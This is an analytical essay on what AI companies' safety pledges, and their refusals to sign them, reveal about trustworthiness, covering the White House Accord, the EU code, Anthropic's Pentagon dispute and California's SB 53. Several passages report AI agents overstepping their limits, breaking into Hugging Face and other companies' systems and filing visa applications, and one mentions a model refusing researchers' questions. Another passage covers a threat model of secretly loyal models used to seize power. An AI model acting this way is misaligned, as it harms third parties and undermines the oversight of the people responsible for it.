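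A missing framework is not strong evidence of bad faith. A company that does not build the most powerful models may have few severe risks to describe. Nvidia, for example, mainly sells chips. All three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) lacked a framework, but Chinese developers have made separate safety commitments at home. METR links to a Carnegie article that describes how closely these resemble the Seoul commitments. The 2023 commitments also suited some signatories poorly, because companies that mostly used other developers' models had promised to guard model weights.

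A published framework does not show that a company is careful, because a signatory could meet the deadline with a few pages of generalities. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents. It also links to a Federation of American Scientists article on the frameworks' weaknesses, including vague thresholds and safeguards that are not cautious enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI had released their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own just before the Seoul summit, so the pledge could have prompted at most eight of the 11 published frameworks. It may have influenced companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which published close to the deadline, but nobody knows how many of them were already writing a framework.

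### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A company that publishes its own framework can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause the development of more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready, but Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. The promise had been more informative than most, because keeping it could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers.

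Such a change has a reasonable defense. A developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers and researchers to less careful companies, and the dangerous models will appear anyway. A safety-minded company might do more good by staying in the race and showing that better safeguards are possible. Against this, Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. A commitment to stop is most valuable when competition makes stopping hard, so one that lasts only until competition becomes intense gives no protection when it is most needed.

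Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it objected less to pausing than to pausing alone. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down until safeguards could catch up. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought regulating every American developer of the most advanced models would be the most effective way to do this. Such a law would address the worry about less careful rivals, at least within the United States, and would make Anthropic's own promise to pause largely unnecessary.

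Anthropic may have intended to pause when it wrote the promise, so none of this shows that it signed in bad faith. But someone who joined the company in 2024 because of that promise was relying on a text the company could change without anyone else's consent, whereas governments that accepted Article VIII of the IMF's treaty could not change its terms on their own.

It would be unfair to treat Anthropic as less trustworthy than a company that never promised to pause. Its policy was public, so outsiders could see the change and criticise it. A company that left a similar promise in place but privately decided to ignore it would seem more trustworthy until it needed to pause. If companies expect more blame for withdrawing a promise than for never making one, they will promise less.

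The Seoul commitments have a related weakness, because each company sets its own thresholds for the risks that would oblige it to hold back a model. A company about to cross a threshold can stop, or it can decide that the threshold was wrong and revise it. The revision may be honest, since people learn more about risks as models improve, but an outsider would have great difficulty telling whether the company made it for that reason or to avoid holding back the model.

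### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four kinds of control that each company agreed to adopt:

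1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the authority to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
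4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The promise about hacking was a response to recent break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In July, a large number of OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

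Models from at least two of the six companies had already done what the companies were now promising to prevent. This does not show that the accord attracted the worst companies, although members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, tended to be the dirtier firms. The incidents are public partly because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and a developer that never looked for such behaviour would have nothing to disclose. The two companies also had the highest disclosure scores in 2024.

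But the incidents are evidence that earlier pledges did not guarantee safe conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the commitments in 2023 and again in Seoul, published their frameworks and documented more of their safety work than anyone else, and they still failed to contain their agents. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, argues that by the companies' own accounts, the warning systems they had built over several years failed, and that they discovered nearly all the problems afterwards. The signatures may have shown outsiders that a company wanted to be careful, but they did not show that it could control what it built.

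Sanger also notes that the accord closely resembles the 2023 commitments. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, told him that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overturned. According to Sanger, the accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to let outside experts work inside their development process. But the text that Republic World quotes requires only an external auditor or evaluator, who might visit once a year. Two weeks earlier, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had separately supported permanent evaluators inside their companies.

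Critics complained mainly about the wording. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said the agreement let companies define safety for themselves and set no consequences for breaking it. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI policy, noted that nobody had defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the signatories had promised independent audits without agreeing who was qualified to carry them out or what independence meant, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has an interest in strict standards, but the Associated Press had found much the same gap in the 2023 commitments.

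Amodei, one of the signatories, said after the signing that "how we address those risks is still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). His caution is understandable, since he had just called for much stronger measures. It also means that in September the six executives had agreed on the topics a safety programme should cover but on little of its content.

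### Executives who attended without signing

Several technology executives went to the White House that day but did not sign. They included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The earlier pledges provide some evidence about whether their absence from the list is meaningful.

| Company | Disclosure score, end of 2024 | Seoul framework on METR's list | Accord of 2026 |
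|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Founder attended, did not sign |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Signed |
| Nvidia | 50% | No | Signed |
| Palantir | 47% | Not a signatory in Seoul | Attended, did not sign |
| xAI | Not scored | Draft | Signed |

The five accord signatories that Wang and her colleagues had scored averaged 71 per cent. Microsoft and Amazon, the two large developers that did not sign, averaged 70 per cent, and both had published the framework they promised in Seoul. Nvidia, which signed the accord, scored lower than both and had no framework on METR's list. On this evidence, the accord was not a good reason to trust Nvidia more than Microsoft.

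The comparison is limited because the scores were almost two years old when the executives signed, and they measure only what companies published. It is also unclear whether Nadella and the others refused. They may have disliked the text or wanted their lawyers to read it, or perhaps nobody asked them. Bezos was not Amazon's chief executive and may not have been able to commit the company. A missing signature is useful evidence only if the person had a real chance to sign, and outsiders can't easily tell who did.

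### Promising what companies already do

Even if Microsoft and Amazon had signed, outsiders would have learned little, because much of the accord describes work that leading developers were already doing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that these companies already run their own evaluations, red-team their models and publish safety assessments. All five signatories that Wang and her colleagues had assessed earned the points for internal and external red-teaming in the 2024 scores. In June, the administration had also set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

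Suppose ten companies are asked to sign a pledge to test their models, and eight already do so. If nobody checks, all ten sign, because none of them has to change anything. If there is a reliable check, the other two must start testing or stay off the list, so the signatures identify companies that test. But the signatures still don't rank the eight, so they wouldn't help a government decide how far to trust Google, OpenAI or Anthropic relative to one another, because all three would pass.

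A pledge to do what some signatories already do can still screen well if it keeps out those who don't, as Article VIII generally did. The accord covers six large developers and involves no inspection. It would be more like Article VIII if it covered hundreds of AI companies, including many that had never tested a model, and if someone inspected them before they signed.

Some parts of the accord may demand more. By the end of 2024, Google was the only one of the five scored signatories whose documents showed that it had given its trust and safety staff real authority over model releases. Having to create a powerful internal team might cost the others money, because the team could delay a profitable product. Hiring an outsider to assess a company's controls is also a larger step than hiring one to attack a single model. A careless company would want to avoid these promises most, but they are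 also the easiest to keep in name only, because it could give the team a title and no power.

There is slight evidence that the accord attracted companies that already used external red-teaming. In 2024, all five scored signatories had earned the point for external red-teaming. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, had earned the point for internal red-teaming but not the one for external red-teaming. Perhaps companies that already invite outsiders to test their systems are more comfortable promising to do so. But the pattern depends on two companies' paperwork and could easily be a coincidence.

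### A model held back

The week Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. People hope safety pledges will lead to decisions like this, but OpenAI made this one before the signing, so the accord can't have caused it.

The earlier promises may have contributed, since OpenAI had promised in Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous and had its own framework to apply. But it also faced other pressures. On the day of the signing, a legal non-profit in California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, had opened an investigation into several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Releasing another model that went beyond its instructions would have been a serious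 commercial risk, even for a developer that had never signed a pledge.

The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model, but it doesn't establish why. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the company in future. If OpenAI acted on its promises, it should behave similarly when the lawsuits are over, but if it acted because regulators and reporters were watching, its restraint may last only as long as they keep watching.

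### Deadlines for the accord

The administration soon tried to make the accord more specific. On 4 October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Later that month, Clayton said the government had to make sure the companies acted on their commitments, and that the task force was considering whether to require them to report incidents.

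On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controlling its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to have" its independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

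These dates make some of the promises much easier to check. In September, a company could claim indefinitely to be working towards an external audit, but after 31 December it will either have hired an auditor or not. If the companies reveal whom they hired, anyone will be able to compare the signatories, as with the Seoul frameworks. The comparison will be crude, because the officials announced no qualifications for the auditor and the companies will apparently write their own minimum standards. A company that misses the date for its board committee can also say that it promised only to aim for that date.

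The timing makes a kept promise harder to interpret than a broken one. The task force's 120 days end at the beginning of February, just after the last deadline. Until then, all six companies have a strong reason to do what they agreed, because a broken promise would strengthen the case for compulsory rules. If one of them still fails to hire an auditor by the end of December, that will be quite informative. If all six hire one, nobody will be able to tell the careful companies from careless ones that acted only because of the threat of a law.

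## AI non-misuse pledges and the refusal to sign

A developer's non-misuse pledge is much harder to check than a pledge to hire an auditor, which anyone can confirm once they know the auditor's name. A harmful use of the developer's models may take place years later, in secret, on a customer's computers, so outsiders have to take much of the pledge on trust. Refusals to sign are also harder to interpret here, because companies and employees have sometimes refused to sign documents that would have removed a limit on harmful uses or silenced criticism.

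### The pledge against autonomous weapons

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise to "neither participate in nor support" making, trading or using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. When the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced the pledge in July 2018, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it. The Future of Life Institute (2018) names Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk among them. The website now shows 5,218 signatures, and anyone can add another by typing a name into a form.

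A company that secretly planned to build such weapons would have lost very little by signing. The pledge has no inspections or penalties, and armed forces rarely let outsiders examine their weapons programmes. The company's main worry would have been awkward questions from its military customers. Many signatories were never likely to build a weapon. University College London and the Swedish AI Society gave up nothing by signing, so their signatures don't show how they would have treated a lucrative military contract. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, had more to lose, so its signature was better evidence.

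It is also unclear what counts as support. If a company sells a general-purpose model to an army, and the army later connects it to a drone, people could reasonably disagree about whether the company has broken its promise. That vagueness might deter a careful company from signing. Outsiders would also be unlikely to learn of the drone, because the army would have no reason to publish how it used the model.

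### Google's weapons and surveillance principles

Google wrote its own promise in June 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a letter protesting its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

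There is some evidence that Google took these principles seriously. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. But it also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might have withdrawn anyway.

Outsiders would have struggled to prove a breach, because a product can have several purposes and countries accept different surveillance norms. Employees were better placed to notice one, but even they had trouble. In August 2024 Time reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations, which they thought conflicted with the principles. The letter cited press reports about those contracts.

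In February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis, who had personally signed the 2018 pledge, announced the change with another executive, James Manyika. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer explicitly rule out weapons or surveillance.

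Hassabis and Manyika had a reasonable argument, since a democracy may be safer if the best developers are willing to work with its armed forces. Removing the list shows that Google wanted to be free to consider work it had previously ruled out. It doesn't show that Google planned to build autonomous weapons, or that Hassabis had broken his pledge. As with Anthropic's promise to pause, people who had relied on the list could not hold the company to it.

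### Promises not to seize power

Forethought warns that someone who controls a very capable AI system could use it to stage a coup, partly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. It recommends that developers adopt rules against this, and two leading developers already have something similar. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

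Someone planning a coup would lose almost nothing by signing a pledge not to misuse AI. If he succeeded, he would control the courts that might have punished him, and if he failed, he would face charges far more serious than breaking a pledge. Refusing to sign would only draw attention to him. Some honest companies might refuse, however, because there is no agreement on when the use of power is illegitimate. For example, it isn't obvious whether a developer should help a government carry out emergency measures before the courts have reviewed them. Untrustworthy developers might therefore sign at a higher rate than trustworthy ones.

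Outsiders would also find it hard to detect a breach before it was too late. According to Forethought, the head of an AI company could use AI to build secret loyalties into other systems that nobody else could detect. A rule for a public model is easier to test, because outsiders can ask the model to help plan a coup and see whether it refuses. But they can't test the versions a company keeps for its own use, and Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models rather than every model it trains.

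A promise not to seize power could still help an engineer whose boss told her to train a secretly loyal model, since she could cite it when she refused. The promise would then bind the company's staff, but it wouldn't help anyone identify a dangerous boss beforehand.

### Signing and refusing the EU code

In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed its entire code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September it had removed eight names and added one, leaving 21. It gave no reason for the removals, and most of the companies removed were little known. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI appeared on both lists. Meta appeared on neither, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

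Meta gave its reasons for not signing the code, unlike the executives who went to the White House in September 2026 but didn't sign the accord. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act required. He added that more than 40 large European businesses had asked for a delay to the Act. xAI called the copyright chapter an over-reach and said that parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

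Some companies signed the code despite having similar objections. Google said when it signed that the code might slow down European AI, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law. Mistral also signed, though its chief executive was among the business leaders who had asked for the delay.

Legal risk may have mattered more to Meta. Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise not to circumvent technical barriers when they collect training data from the web, and to exclude websites known for piracy. Authors were suing Meta in the United States over its use of pirated books, and it may not have wanted to sign a document that the plaintiffs' lawyers could quote. But Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, even though Anthropic was facing a similar lawsuit and OpenAI was facing several.

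Meta also had a commercial reason to refuse. It had released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, and a developer can't easily monitor or correct a model that runs on other people's computers. Some of the code's safety measures would therefore have been more burdensome for Meta than for a company that keeps its weights private. This explanation is also incomplete, because Mistral releases model weights too and still signed.

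There is no good evidence that Meta refused to sign because it intended to do something dangerous. The AI Act and the Commission's power to impose fines applied to Meta whether or not it signed. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might have done better to sign, since the Commission had offered signatories more trust and less paperwork. Meta also signed the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord, so it evidently didn't object to pledges in general.

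xAI's partial signature is more informative than a complete refusal, because it shows which part of the code the company was willing to accept. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. For someone worried about catastrophic risks, xAI's signature on that chapter may matter more than a small developer's signature on the whole code. However, xAI also had a reputation to repair. Three weeks before it signed, its chatbot, Grok, had published posts praising Hitler. Companies with damaged reputations had more to gain from joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, and the same may have been true here.

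Later events don't show which companies were more careful. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta said it had removed those passages. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Both cases involved serious harm, but the code's safety chapter mainly covers other dangers, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta and xAI could have kept every promise in that chapter without preventing either case. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and both had agents that broke into other companies' systems.

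### OpenAI's exit agreements

Meta could refuse to sign the EU code and still sell its products in Europe, but refusing to sign could be more expensive for employees leaving OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a share in the company's value that they had already earned and that could be worth far more than their salary.

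Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched the future of AI and its governance, left OpenAI that April and refused to sign. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. By his account, the equity he expected to lose was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Self-interest does not easily explain his decision. He may have hoped to build a career as a critic, but he could hardly have expected to earn back so much money. Someone who wanted to leak secrets would have done better to sign, keep the equity and leak anonymously. A cautious lawyer might have advised him against a lifelong promise that he could break by accident, but that alone would seldom persuade someone to give up most of his savings. He most likely refused on principle, though resentment of his former employer could have played some part.

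OpenAI could correctly infer from his refusal that he was a bad risk, because he was likely to criticise the company. The refusal also showed the public that he valued his freedom to speak about possible dangers more than a large sum of money, which made him a useful witness.

The employees who signed are harder to judge. Some presumably had no complaints. Others may have agreed with Kokotajlo but been unable to afford his decision, like the Italian professor who wept because he had young children to support. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't distinguish employees who were content from those whom OpenAI had paid to keep quiet, so the lack of criticism was poor evidence that the staff trusted the company.

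Companies often include such promises in severance agreements, and they have a legitimate interest in protecting themselves from malicious attacks. But they usually offer extra money in return, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to do so. He may have signed them without noticing the clause.

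Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo did not have to forfeit his equity, but his refusal was still strong evidence about him because he expected to lose the equity when he refused.

### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic would not accept the provision for the use of Claude in mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the negotiations and quotes many of the emails and statements.

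Anthropic had always prohibited those two uses in its terms for the department. With the restrictions in force, officials gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions before putting Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Its terms already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations.

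These two restrictions were a weak kind of non-misuse pledge. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude, so it had to trust the department to comply. Any developer that wanted to look principled could easily have put similar words in a contract. The restrictions became better evidence of Anthropic's intentions when the department threatened to punish the company for keeping them.

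In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. He said the department had declined an offer of joint research on this problem. He opposed mass domestic surveillance even when it was legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because the law does not yet forbid it.

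The department thought these decisions belonged to the government. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". This argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of a software company. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, a commander might not know which tools he could use until he needed them.

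Emil Michael, the under secretary who conducted the negotiations, complained that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably see it as a veto. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

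Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They were less contradictory than he suggested, because an army can depend on a product without trusting the company that makes it. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

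### Why Anthropic refused

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later backed away from much of this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Their remaining argument was that the government couldn't trust the company.

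The department's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and said, "I think we are very close here." A saboteur would gladly have signed that contract, so a signature should not have reassured anyone who suspected sabotage. It would have been more reassuring to an official who mainly worried that Anthropic might challenge how the department used Claude.

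Anthropic may have had commercial motives. It markets itself as a careful developer, and publicly opposing the Pentagon could attract customers and staff. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity. But the company told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It had an interest in making this figure sound large, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, assured customers that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. Still, the immediate financial risk was considerable, and nobody could have been sure in February that the good publicity would outweigh it. Fear of liability may also have contributed, because a company whose model killed the wrong people could face lawsuits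 and lasting disgrace.

Principle therefore seems to explain much of Anthropic's refusal, though refusing may also have served its long-term commercial interest. Accepting the clause does not show that a company lacked principles. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break, reportedly with a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". OpenAI's signature is consistent with a belief that technical safeguards would work better than contractual limits, a belief that elected officials should make these decisions, and a desire for the business.

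### Two courts and two questions

On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law Hegseth had used, which refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law, which covers risks from "any person".

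Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, even without a finding of bad intent. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The California court had given that incident little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this law, too, required malicious intent.

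Neither court thought that Anthropic was trying to harm the country. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, credited it with "noble intentions", RedState reports. The courts disagreed about the government's motives. The California judge concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, while the Washington majority found that they had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court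 would probably agree to rehear it.

A supplier's refusal to sign can reasonably worry a defence ministry while reassuring a citizen who fears surveillance. Suppose the ministry asks 100 suppliers to accept any lawful use, and 20 refuse. Of the 100, 20 would interfere with a military operation they disliked, and 12 of these are among the refusers. The ministry is right to be wary, because 60 per cent of the refusers would interfere, compared with 10 per cent of the signers. Suppose also that 30 of the 100 would turn down a lawful but abusive surveillance project, and that 18 of these are among the refusers. The citizen would be right to prefer the refusers, since 90 per cent of them would turn the project down, compared with 15 per cent of the signers.

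Signing a pledge to hold back dangerous models restricts a company, so a refusal might suggest that it wants more freedom to take risks. But refusing the "any lawful use" clause is more restrictive than signing it. A customer who counted signatures without reading the documents would give Anthropic and Meta the same mark for refusing one, although Anthropic refused to give up limits and Meta refused to accept them.

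### What happens when refusal is punished

The department could have acted on its concerns without calling Anthropic a security risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued in court that a government that finds a model unsuitable can just stop buying it. The California court agreed that the department was free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. But ending its own purchases would not have stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. The department asked some of them to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, which a contractor can at least check in its own records.

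The label may also change what other developers will promise. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes a brief by 17 former officials, who argued that no company could keep a commitment to safety if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation. The brief supports Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and the government replies that it is only protecting military operations. But the officials' concern fits what happened at the University of California, where many objectors signed to keep their jobs. A supplier with doubts about autonomous weapons now has a strong reason to accept the clause and keep quiet about them. The Pentagon would then know less about that supplier than it knew about Anthropic.

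## Checks and penalties behind AI pledges

The Pentagon penalized a company that refused to sign, but a penalty makes signatures more informative only if it applies to those who sign falsely. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, introduced that kind of penalty for AI developers.

### A law against false safety claims

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this applies to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces the risk that a single incident involving its models will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in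 damage. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish something similar, but a large developer that breaks its framework now violates California law.

These companies are also banned from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks or whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it works best on claims about what a company has already done, which investigators can check against its records.

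The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while amending the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. If the company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected fine for a false statement is $100,000. That is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of releasing a profitable model early, so deterrence would have to come mainly from fear of embarrassment.

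Employees can make detection more likely. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who work on the risk of serious incidents for reporting grave dangers or violations of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection is narrower than the freedom Daniel Kokotajlo wanted when he left OpenAI, because it excludes most employees and doesn't cover criticism in the press.

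SB 53 is less useful for non-misuse pledges. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer could probably lie about its limits on lawful military or surveillance work without violating the law. The law also may not last. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the administration's efforts to replace state rules with a national policy.

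### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking that framework. The group said that the framework required extra safeguards at this level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

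OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in a safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

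If OpenAI's reading of the framework was honest and reasonable, the good-faith exemption would protect its statement that it had complied. The exemption doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, but a court would first have to decide what the framework required. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the complaint remains an allegation.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. Under the law, he said, a developer can "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it when necessary, as long as it is honest about the plan. These low demands also limit how well SB 53 can screen companies, since a careless one can write an undemanding framework, follow it and truthfully say so.

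### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies of any size that deceive consumers. Under its policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC has used this power against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, and it could treat a safety pledge the same way if customers relied on it when choosing a product. But a promise to a foreign government may not affect anybody's purchase, and a claim to "take safety seriously" is too vague to prove false.

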